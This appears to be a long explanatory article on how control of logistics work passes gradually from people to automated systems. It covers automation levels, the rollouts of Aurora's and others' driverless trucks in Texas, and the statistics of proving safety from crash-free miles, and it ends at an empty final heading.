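# The gradual handover of control from people to AI systems in logistics

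## What is handed over, and in what steps

Logistics is the work of moving and storing goods between the places that make them and the people who use them. Companies have long used software to help plan this work, and they increasingly let software, robots and automated vehicles do parts of it. A handover is the transfer of all or part of a decision or task from a person to an automated system. It is gradual when it happens in stages, between which people still do some of the work, check it, or stand ready to take it back.

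A warehouse that supplies bottled water to shops needs someone to forecast how much the shops will sell, order that amount from the bottler, book a carrier (a trucking company) to collect it, and choose a route. Someone drives the truck, and other people load and unload it. Someone also has to handle exceptions, the cases the plan did not cover, such as a half-filled order from the bottler, a collapsed pallet, or a road closed by snow.

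Some of these jobs are much easier to automate than others. A forecast is a calculation on stored data, and a planner can correct a bad one the next morning. Driving requires reacting within a second or so to strangers on a public road, and loading requires handling awkwardly shaped objects. A company can use algorithmic forecasts for years while people still drive all its vehicles, so there is no single answer to how automated it is.

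### Stages and levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In carrier booking, that means collecting rates and truck availability, estimating which carrier is likely to be late, picking one, and sending the booking. A company can automate these stages separately. Software might rank the carriers and leave the choice to a clerk, or the clerk might analyse the options and choose a carrier, then let software send the booking.

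Within a stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation for remotely controlled vehicles that search for objects on the seabed and pick them up. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. Above that, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at the next level it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the highest level it acts without regard to the person.

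The degree of automation combines stages and levels, so a system has a higher degree if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. A higher degree tends to improve routine work but leave people worse prepared for a failure. However, there is no agreed way to decide whether a system that analyses the data entirely by itself and leaves the choice to a person is more automated than one that gives light help with the analysis and also suggests an action.

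### One order, five arrangements

Suppose the warehouse sells 60 cases of water a day and the bottler takes five days to deliver. The planner orders every Monday. Monday's order arrives on Saturday, and the next one arrives a week later, so the stock on hand plus the new order must last 12 days. With a cushion of 100 cases, the target is 60 × 12 + 100 = 820 cases. If 400 are on the shelf, the planner orders 420.

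In the least automated arrangement, the system only reports that 400 cases are left, and the planner estimates demand and calculates the order. Next, the company has the system forecast sales of 60 cases a day, but the planner still decides what to buy. Then the system proposes an order of 420 cases for the planner to approve. A planner who knows that a festival is coming to town may raise it to 600. When a person changes or rejects a decision that an algorithm has proposed, it is called an override.

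In the fourth arrangement, the system places the order at five o'clock unless the planner vetoes it. In the fifth, it places the order without consulting the planner, who sees it in a weekly summary, if at all.

The arithmetic is the same in the last three arrangements. The big change is from waiting for approval to waiting for a veto, because it alters what happens when the planner does nothing. If the planner is off sick and approval is required, no order goes out and the shelves may run empty. With a veto, 420 cases arrive whether or not anybody has thought about the festival. The veto also lets the company add thousands of products without hiring more planners, because an order can go out without taking any of a planner's time. That is much of its appeal, and also why it can be a much weaker check than it looks on paper.

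Companies need not follow this order. In one common arrangement, a planner sets a minimum stock level by hand and a computer reorders whenever stock falls below it. The computer makes the purchase by itself, but the planner still judges future demand.

### The driving levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) sorts driving automation into six levels, and its revision (SAE International, 2021) keeps the same six names. The levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and reacts, and who takes over when the system fails or the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. This domain is the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which the maker designed the system to work.

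| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Taking over | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Person on call in the vehicle or at a distance | Limited |
| 4 High | System | System | System | Limited |
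| 5 Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the person and the system share the driving, and both watch the road at the same time. At Level 3 they take turns. The system drives without supervision, but the person must respond when it signals for help, with at least several seconds' notice. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person ready to respond. If a sensor fails, it might pull onto the shoulder, stop and call for assistance by itself.

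SAE International's levels of driving automation cover only moment-to-moment driving. They exclude trip scheduling and the choice of destination, so even a Level 5 truck would need a dispatcher, or other software, to decide where it should go and with what load.

SAE International has said explicitly that its numbered levels are categories, which do not rank systems by merit or sophistication or imply an order of deployment. Shuttles on enclosed courses, such as those at airports, have run at Level 4 for decades, helped by barriers that keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

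Carmakers have not climbed the levels in order either. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's update of the 7 Series, and that analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. The equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Both companies are instead selling more capable versions of Level 2, in which the driver stays responsible. The industry calls these "Level 2+", although the SAE scheme does not allow qualified or fractional levels. The episode shows that an intermediate level can be a poor commercial choice, though private motorists choosing options on an expensive car are a poor guide to what a freight company will do with a truck.

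### Degree, domain and people standing by

In the water order, the system took over more and more of one decision. A company can also keep the degree of automation the same and widen the domain in which the system works. SAE International gives the example of an automated truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. The operator could add night driving, then rain, then another route, and the truck would remain at Level 4. A description of the truck therefore needs both its level and its domain. The rough equivalent for ordering software is the range of products, suppliers and sums of money it may handle. Bottled water would probably be added well before Christmas trees because it sells steadily.

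The number of people standing by can fall without any change in the degree of automation or the domain. A truck may begin with a safety driver, who supervises the automated driving and must take over when needed. Later the operator may replace the safety driver with an observer, who rides along but has no driving duty, and eventually leave the cab empty. These steps don't change the truck's SAE level, because a system that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even during tests in which a person supervises from the driver's seat. Two trucks can therefore have the same level and route even though only one has a paid driver on board to catch its mistakes.

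A vehicle with an empty cab may still receive remote assistance, which is help given from a distance when the vehicle is in a situation it cannot resolve. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an American industry programme, recommends how to train, qualify and periodically retrain the people who assist Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026). But a system that relies on a remote person to take over when it fails, even occasionally, is Level 3 under SAE International's definitions.

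A company can advance along one of these lines while moving back along another. When it opens a new route, it may well put safety drivers back in the cab on that route, so the number of driverless trucks, or the miles of road they cover, can mislead if taken alone.

### Authority and autonomy

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can take actions themselves, complicate the handover further because they can work towards a goal without a fixed procedure. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice.

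Authority and autonomy can vary separately. If a company lets an agent spend up to €10,000 on any product in the warehouse, but a planner reads every order before it goes out, the agent has wide authority and little autonomy. If the agent can reorder only bottled water, but nobody checks its orders, it has narrow authority and high autonomy. Widening the domain mostly adds authority, while removing approvals, or the people who give them, adds autonomy.

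Trumpler and colleagues list replenishment, production scheduling and transport planning among the activities that can be delegated to AI agents, with people typically setting the limits and supervising. Agents may also watch for odd patterns in demand, which people then validate, or allocate work among other agents, the role that gives an agent the most influence over the whole system. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum AI to automate a large share of its smaller supplier negotiations. In the scheme that Trumpler and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a person owns the goal at every level of autonomy, but the agent takes over more of the work at each step. At first it only executes tasks, then it also draws them up, then it breaks the goal into parts, and finally it interprets what the goal means.

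More autonomy does not guarantee a better result. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulated beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain each order stock from the next one up. They found only a weak link between autonomy and cost. More autonomous agents helped companies near the brewery and hurt those near the customer. A simulated game is limited evidence about real warehouses, but this result is a reason not to treat autonomy as a stand-in for competence.

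Autonomy can also grow without anyone granting it. After a year of sensible proposals, the planner who must approve each order of water may start approving them all without reading them. The formal arrangement has not changed, and the company could not name a date on which it handed over the decision.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that logistics companies tend to hand jobs to machines gradually. A company usually gives the machines a little more control, uses them in a few more settings, or has fewer people stand by, and it stops keeping someone able to step in only after a substantial period.

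The claim that control is handed over gradually is informative only if it means that, for one job at one site, a person and a machine are both involved for months or years. Otherwise, any change looks gradual when divided into small enough steps. Even a warehouse that switches all its products to automatic ordering over a weekend does so one product after another.

Industry-wide figures cannot show whether individual warehouses hand over control gradually. If every new warehouse opened fully automated and every old one stayed manual until it closed, the share of automated warehouses would rise smoothly for decades, even though no site had gone through a gradual handover. Some sites are automated from the start, and they are the most obvious exceptions to gradual handover.

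The strongest evidence against the claim that handover is gradual would be a company that removed people from an existing job in one move, across the full range of conditions in which they had worked, and had no need to bring them back. One such company would be an exception, but a regular pattern of them would refute the claim. Skipping an SAE level would not count, because the levels are not a sequence that developers must follow. A developer can aim for Level 4 from the first day and still spend years with safety drivers aboard. An abandoned product, such as a Level 3 option that few buyers wanted, would not count either, because no handover was completed.

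Handover may be gradual only because machines improve gradually, and people leave each job as soon as a machine can do it. Another possibility is that people stay on after that point because proof of safety comes slowly, awkward tasks are left over, planners hesitate, or laws, liability and labour agreements keep them there. This second explanation would be more plausible if capable systems worked beside human backups for years, and less plausible if companies dismissed the backups as soon as tests went well. In practice the two explanations are hard to distinguish, because the human backup is often part of how a company finds out whether the machine is good enough.

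## How driverless trucks went into service in Texas

Aurora Innovation, a company in Pittsburgh, has hauled customers' freight on Texas highways since spring 2025 with no person responsible for driving. As a publicly traded company, it reports mileage and fleet size to investors every quarter. Those reports show when each step of the handover happened and who was still in the cab afterwards.

Aurora makes the Aurora Driver, a package of sensors, computers and software for Level 4 driving, and installs it in trucks from manufacturers such as Volvo and Paccar, the American owner of the Peterbilt and Kenworth brands. The manufacturers had a say in when the trucks could run without a person in the cab.

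### Four years with safety drivers

For more than four years, Aurora hauled customers' freight with a safety driver at the wheel. By the end of April 2025, according to Aurora, it had delivered over 10,000 loads and covered three million miles this way. These customers included the trucking company Hirschbach Motor Lines, which became one of the first to use the driverless service.

Aurora removed the safety driver once it had closed its safety case, meaning that it judged its safety argument and evidence complete for the route it wanted to open. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, reported that the testing covered nearly 10,000 requirements and included 2.7 million tests (Urmson, 2025). Aurora briefed federal and Texas agencies beforehand, but Texas already allowed driverless vehicles, and Aurora itself approved the truck for driverless use.

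Driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston began on 27 April 2025. The automated system took over all the driving on that route, including the response to a breakdown. The truck had duplicate brakes, steering, power and computers so that it could pull over by itself if one of them failed. Its operational design domain was limited to one stretch of highway, by day, in reasonable weather. People still arranged the loads, gave remote assistance, recovered trucks that stopped and drove the last miles to customers' sites.

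Axios, in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, reported that an Aurora employee rode in the back of the cab on some of these trips, when the company expected bad weather. The system did not yet drive in such weather, so a truck that met a storm would pull over, and the employee could then switch it to manual and finish the trip. The employee was there to save time and did not supervise the driving.

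### Paccar's request

On 16 May 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora moved the observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat and made this standard practice. Paccar had requested the change because of what Urmson called "certain prototype parts" in the truck it had supplied. Urmson wrote that Aurora's tests showed no need for the change, but that the company respected its long-standing partner's wishes. The Aurora Driver still handled all the driving, including pulling over in an emergency. An Aurora spokesperson said observers "could be in any seat", according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026).

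Urmson did not say which parts he meant, and Paccar declined to comment to Axios. The two companies had already shown signs of disagreement. The Peterbilt logo had been removed or covered in Aurora's photographs of the launch. Two days before the announcement, Bleecker Street Research, a firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report suggesting that Aurora and Paccar disagreed about when to remove the driver. The firm stood to gain from bad news about Aurora, but Paccar's request fits the report's account.

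An observer with no driving duty probably could not have helped if a prototype steering or brake part failed at highway speed, because the person could assist only once the truck had stopped. Having an observer on board may therefore have done more to reassure Paccar than to catch failures, though without an explanation from Paccar this is a guess. Aurora owned the trucks and had approved them itself, yet it gave way. It had good reason to keep Paccar happy because it was relying on manufacturers such as Paccar to build self-driving trucks in large numbers later.

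The truck's SAE level, its route and the system's authority over the driving all stayed the same. Aurora correctly went on counting the miles as driverless, because nobody in the cab was responsible for driving. But there was now someone in the cab, and on the older trucks there would be for more than a year.

### Night, distance and weather

Urmson had written that the change would not affect Aurora's development plans, and in one respect that was true. With an observer in the seat, Aurora released a series of software updates that expanded the conditions in which its trucks could drive themselves. The Dallas Express reported that night driving between Dallas and Houston began on 27 July 2025. According to Aurora, this more than doubled the time a truck could spend working.

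In October 2025 Aurora opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, but only westbound. According to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the company was still validating the return trip. It also had to test the system in West Texas dust storms, in which a truck slows down and, if dust blocks too much of its sensors' view, pulls over or leaves the highway.

The January 2026 release added the return trip and an extension to Phoenix, Arizona. At launch, Aurora had promised both El Paso and Phoenix by the end of 2025, so Phoenix was slightly late. *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the full run from Fort Worth to Phoenix is over 1,000 miles and takes about 15 hours. A human driver in the United States may drive for only 11 hours before a long rest, so this was the first step to include a trip that no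 lone driver could legally complete without one.

Weather was the most disruptive restriction. It held up driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time during 2025, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The January release allowed driving in rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora left more severe rain and the full range of complicated roadworks to the next release.

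Aurora again started with safety drivers on each new route. It began supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, in February 2026 and approved the route for driverless trucks about six weeks later. That was far less time than the four years before the first launch, which suggests that most of the early effort went into abilities that carry over from one highway to another. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes safety drivers still at work between Dallas and Oklahoma City, and supervised tests of weigh stations and of refuelling at truck stops.

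A year after the launch, safety drivers still supervised most of Aurora's new miles. Between the end of January and the end of April 2026, the company's total commercial miles, both supervised and driverless, rose from about 4.5 million to 5.3 million. Its driverless miles rose by about 120,000 over roughly the same months, so only about one new mile in seven was driverless.

Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025 but cut the number early in 2026 to free trucks for validating new routes and preparing its next hardware. Driverless mileage kept growing because each remaining truck drove more. Those hauling for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week.

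### A new truck and an empty cab

On 22 July 2026, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks that run without an observer, missing its second-quarter target by three weeks. The trucks are International LT tractors, which the engineering company Roush equips with Aurora's hardware and duplicate safety systems. Aurora completed a new safety case for the truck and hardware, then started again on the original route between Dallas and Houston.

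Aurora removed its observers by changing trucks, but Paccar still did not yet plan to take drivers out of its own autonomous trucks, its chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Volvo's factory-built trucks, which also use the Aurora Driver, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2026, as Transport Topics reported in *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Volvo planned to start driverless operation in the first quarter of 2027.

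That summer, the International trucks running Aurora's driving system had no observer, the Peterbilts still had one, and the Volvos had not yet reached the driverless stage. These differences matched the truck's manufacturer more closely than anything known about the driving. This is some evidence that people stay in the cab for reasons besides the software's ability to drive, though not clean evidence, because a truck's duplicate brakes and steering are part of what makes it safe without a driver, and Volvo was still checking the low-level software of its own vehicles.

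Aurora used the new trucks only for customers that had approved driverless operations, so the change spread contract by contract. One of these customers was Detmar Logistics, which hauls sand for oil and gas wells. Detmar's runs had begun with safety drivers while Aurora waited for the new trucks.

Even in the new trucks, a member of Aurora's roadside assistance team sometimes rides in the back to help with breakdowns and gather feedback. Aurora says that this person neither drives nor supervises, so by its account the trip is driverless. These trips should still not count towards miles with an empty cab, because someone is aboard.

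### Counting the miles

The table gives Aurora's own running totals of driverless miles. The last column shows that readers can tell little from those totals about who was in the cab.

| Date | Driverless miles so far | Trucks | What was new | Who was aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | Over 1,200 | Not given | Dallas–Houston by day | Observer in the back on some trips |
| 16 May 2025 | Over 6,000 | Not given | Nothing | Observer in the driver's seat |
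| July 2025 | Over 20,000 (end of June) | 3 driverless | Night driving | Observer |
| October 2025 | Over 100,000 | 5 driverless | Fort Worth to El Paso | Observer |
| January 2026 | Over 250,000 | 10 driverless in December, then fewer | Phoenix; rain, fog and wind | Observer |
| April 2026 | Over 370,000 | Smaller driverless fleet | Dallas–Laredo | Observer |
| July 2026 | Nearly 440,000 (end of June) | 25 in operation, a handful of them new | International trucks | No observer in new trucks |
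| October 2026 | Over 500,000 | About 30 in operation | More International trucks | No observer in new trucks |

Aurora doesn't separately report miles driven with an empty cab. According to FreightWaves, the observer rode in the rest of Aurora's driverless fleet until the new trucks arrived. If so, the only miles before then that could have been driven with an empty cab are the roughly 6,000 from before 16 May 2025, and an employee rode in the back on some of those trips. Those 6,000 miles are less than 2% of Aurora's driverless miles through the end of June 2026.

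Aurora then added roughly 60,000 miles by 8 October, bringing its driverless total to the half million that Financial Express reported for that date. Peterbilts with observers must have driven some of those added miles, and some of the new trucks carried roadside staff. So fewer than about 70,000 of the first half-million driverless miles can have been driven with nobody aboard, and the true number is probably much lower. Aurora attributes no collisions in its driverless miles to the system, but either total is small for judging a truck's safety.

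### The target of 200 trucks

In October 2025 Aurora said it would end 2026 with hundreds of driverless trucks, and in February 2026 it specified more than 200. On 28 October 2026 its target was still 200, and over 20 new trucks were built and about to join the fleet, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Aurora did not expect production to reach 20 trucks a week until early December. Management blamed the delay on late hardware and quality checks on components at partners' factories, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

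In early December, Aurora was still short of its year-end target of 200 driverless trucks. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors that gives share prices from the evening of 4 December, still puts the number built or in the fleet at more than 20. Four weeks at 20 trucks a week would add 80, for a total of about 130 with the 30 or so trucks operating in October and the 20 then waiting to join them. To reach 200, Aurora would need a much faster rate, or a large batch finished in November that these reports missed.

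For most of 2025, the need for permission and proof of safety seems to have slowed the handover. By late 2026 a shortage of finished trucks was also slowing it, even after federal regulators removed one obstacle in October by letting a stopped truck flash lights on its cab instead of having a driver set out warning triangles. The number of driverless trucks can therefore rise slowly because few are being built, so a slow rise is little evidence of a company's caution.

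### Kodiak and Bot Auto

Kodiak AI, another American developer, went driverless before Aurora, in an easier setting. It supplies trucks to Atlas Energy Solutions, which delivers sand to oil and gas wells in West Texas, largely over private roads. By early May 2025, those trucks had run for more than 750 hours with no human driver on board, and Atlas had committed to an initial order of 100 (The Robot Report, *Aurora begins driverless commercial trucking in Texas*, 2025).

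Kodiak has been slower to run trucks without a person on public highways. In September 2026 its trucks between Dallas and Houston still carried one, though the company planned to change that by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The magazine calls this person a safety observer, but it reports that the trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control, which suggests that the observer could have to. That role is closer to a safety driver's than to that of the observers in Aurora's Peterbilts. In November Kodiak was still aiming to launch with no one in the cab by the end of the year, according to Benzinga's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). For at least 16 months, the company therefore ran some trucks with no driver and others with a person ready to step in, depending on the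 road.

Bot Auto, a Houston company founded in 2023, appears not to have used an observer. On 29 April 2026, one of its trucks carried a load about 230 miles from Houston to Hutchins, just south of Dallas, with nobody aboard. It left shortly after 1 a.m. and arrived before 5 a.m., according to Truck News' *Bot Auto completes humanless commercial truckload delivery*. A freight broker had booked the load for a real customer.

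*Houston, We Don't Have a Problem* (Bot Auto, 2026) presents the run as the industry's first commercial highway load with no human involved in the driving. But Aurora's cabs were apparently sometimes empty a year earlier, since Urmson said observers had ridden on only some of its early trips. Bot Auto's claim to be first therefore seems to depend on its stricter standard, which also rules out fast remote help.

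Bot Auto's run is consistent with a gradual handover. The company describes it as its first commercial load without a safety driver, so people had been in the cab on earlier ones, and the announcement concerns one trip on one route. Bot Auto had 12 tractors at the time. Staff may still watch the truck's progress from a distance, and they can help once it has brought itself to a safe state. The company's founder, Xiaodi Hou, told Fox News for *Humanless big rig completes first US freight run* that the design never relies on a person to notice, decide or react within one minute to keep the truck safe.

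## Why proof of safety accumulates slowly

Serious crashes are rare even with ordinary human drivers, so a vehicle must cover a very long distance before a clean record is strong evidence that it is safe. A company that has just taken its safety drivers out of the cab has not covered that distance, which gives it a reason to expand in small steps.

### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance, r, of a failure in every mile it drives, where a failure is any event the company chooses to count, such as a crash or a death. Its chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ.

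If the true failure rate is one per million miles, a vehicle has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so a million failure-free miles is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The chance of three million failure-free miles is only about 5% at that rate, and smaller at higher rates. Statisticians would say that such a record shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million miles.

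To find the distance for any rate r and confidence level C, set (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r)

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is about −3, and when r is small the bottom is almost exactly −r, so n ≈ 3/r. Conversely, after n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show that an automated vehicle does no worse. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

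That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Once deaths occur, the developer has to estimate a rate from a count, and chance has a large effect on small counts. Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires a count of about 96 deaths, from (1.96 / 0.2)². At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. The table gives the distances for three kinds of failure.

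| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

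Crashes and injuries happen far more often than deaths, so a developer can estimate their rates sooner. It may then argue that a vehicle with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. This is plausible but goes beyond the data, because a vehicle could avoid minor crashes in traffic and still make a rare, fatal mistake at highway speed.

The number of miles needed also depends on how sure people want to be. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, and at that standard about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

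### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Earlier that year, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

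Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles required in Kalra and Paddock's most favourable case, in which nobody dies. But Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether it met that condition. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it estimates 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. One or two more Waymo crashes would change the percentage by several points, but the gap is much too wide to be luck.

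These are the company's own estimates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars were in 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers in 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco it was 35% lower. IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage, and could not calculate a rate for any other company because none had published enough data.

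Crash data from driverless cars is of limited use to a freight company for two reasons. Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so they are a poor guide to how a heavy truck would perform on a highway at night. The cars also often travel empty, which reduces injuries but isn't evidence of better driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half the driverless vehicles in crashes had no passenger, and that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone.

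### Aurora's half million

By January 2026, Aurora had driven 250,000 driverless miles and attributed no crashes during those miles to its system. Dividing three by 250,000 gives an upper bound of 12 crashes per million miles. By October the total had passed half a million miles, which lowers the bound to 6.

Both bounds are above the human crash rate, whether that is Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles or IIHS's figure of 4.06 for Waymo's cities. A truck that crashed as often as the average American vehicle would have a 62% chance of driving 250,000 miles without a crash and a 39% chance of driving 500,000. A very safe truck would probably produce Aurora's record, but one with an average crash rate could easily produce it too.

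Even this comparison is too favorable to Aurora, because a police-reported rate includes every vehicle in a crash, whoever caused it, while Aurora counts only crashes that it blames on its own system. Crashes in which someone else hits the automated vehicle are a large share of the total for such vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the automated vehicle was hit about eight times for every time it hit someone else. A fair benchmark for Aurora's count would include only the crashes that human drivers cause. That rate must be lower than the overall one, so Aurora would need even more clean miles to beat it.

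Crash counts also depend on the threshold for reporting. American regulators require companies to report even automated-vehicle crashes that are far too minor for a police report. IIHS reviewed 736 of the reported crashes and judged only 22% likely to be police-reportable (Carrier Management, 2026). Companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's wording. More generally, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) notes that a raw count of incidents reflects how readily people report them and how much they use the system, as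 well as how often it does harm.

Neither human benchmark covers heavy trucks alone. Kalra and Paddock's rates combine cars, motorcycles, trucks and buses, and IIHS's come from cities. A truck that stays mostly on highways meets fewer junctions and pedestrians per mile, so its crash rate is probably lower than either benchmark, though its weight makes a death more likely when it does crash. A proper benchmark would cover human-driven tractor-trailers on the same highways and at the same hours as the automated trucks. If the crash rate to beat were lower, Aurora's half million miles would fall even further short of proving safety.

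### Growing by a third at a time

A company that cannot yet prove its trucks are safe can still limit the harm they might do by driving them in stages. After n miles without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile. If it then drives another n/3 miles, it should expect at most (3/n) × (n/3) = 1 failure, even if the true rate is at that limit. If those miles also pass without a failure, the total rises to 4n/3 and the limit on the failure rate falls by a quarter, so the next stage can be a third longer.

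A company that starts with one million clean miles adds about 333,000 in the first stage. Its total is about 18 million after 10 stages and passes 275 million after 20. If it instead went straight from one million miles to 275 million, it would risk about 820 failures at the highest failure rate consistent with its record.

This illustration assumes that the failure rate stays constant, the new miles resemble the old ones, and no failures occur at any stage. It also assumes that the company accepts one expected failure per stage in the worst case, which may be reasonable if a failure is a dented bumper, but not if it is a death. A company that would accept only a tenth of an expected failure per stage would have to limit each stage to n/30 miles, and would need more than 170 stages to cover the same distance.

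Waymo's mileage has grown at nearly the rate in the illustration, rising almost 30% a quarter from 96 million miles in June 2025 (according to EVMagz) to 271 million a year later. This is probably a coincidence, since a taxi fleet's growth also depends on cars, permits and customers.

Aurora plans to grow much faster. If it had 200 trucks and each drove 4,000 miles a week, as those hauling for Werner did, they would cover 800,000 miles a week, more than all the driverless miles Aurora had accumulated by October 2026. The rule in the illustration would allow a next stage of about 170,000 miles, which that fleet would finish in a day and a half. Aurora will not add all its trucks on one day, but it is clearly relying on more than its count of clean miles. Slow statistical proof can explain why a company starts with a few trucks on one route, but it cannot by itself explain how fast the company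 expands afterwards.

### New roads and new software

The staged rule fails when the next miles differ from the earlier ones, and a handover usually consists of changes that make them differ. Each time the company adds a route or starts driving at night or in rain, it needs new software or new evidence that the old software works in the new conditions.

Insurers face a similar problem when a customer has only a short record. They blend the customer's own record with the average for similar customers, and give the customer's record more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, and averaged 5.6. These rates are higher than those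 IIHS calculated because they include minor crashes.

The weight on a city's own record is m / (m + K), where m is the city's mileage in the data. K measures how noisy a city's record is compared with the real differences between cities, and Jang's results imply a K of about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46. Austin, with 7 million, gets 0.12, so the method treats most of its bad record as possible bad luck and estimates its rate as 0.12 × 10.2 + 0.88 × 5.6, or a little over 6.

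Austin's own record gets a low weight because 7 million miles are too few to rely on alone, so the insurer falls back on an average across cities that may not fit Austin. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, a single shared rate did far worse than models that allowed cities to differ. For Miami, where the model had no local data, the 95% range ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, too wide to be very useful. The central estimates for new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also well below the rate in any of the four cities Jang measured, which is a reason to distrust the model's forecasts.

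Software changes also add uncertainty. In Jang's model, crash rates differed more between software versions than between cities, although there were only three versions to compare. On the strictest view, each new version's safety record starts at zero. The January 2026 release was the fourth since Aurora's launch nine months earlier. If a version drove 120,000 miles without a crash, roughly the distance Aurora's driverless trucks covered between January and April, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 25 per million miles.

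Most of a system's abilities carry over from one version to the next, so the strict view is too strict. They also carry over between roads, as Aurora's quick approval of the Laredo route suggests. Aurora says it can now map a new route largely automatically after a person has driven it once. But a count of miles cannot show how much carries over, so the company has to establish that in other ways.

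### Evidence besides miles

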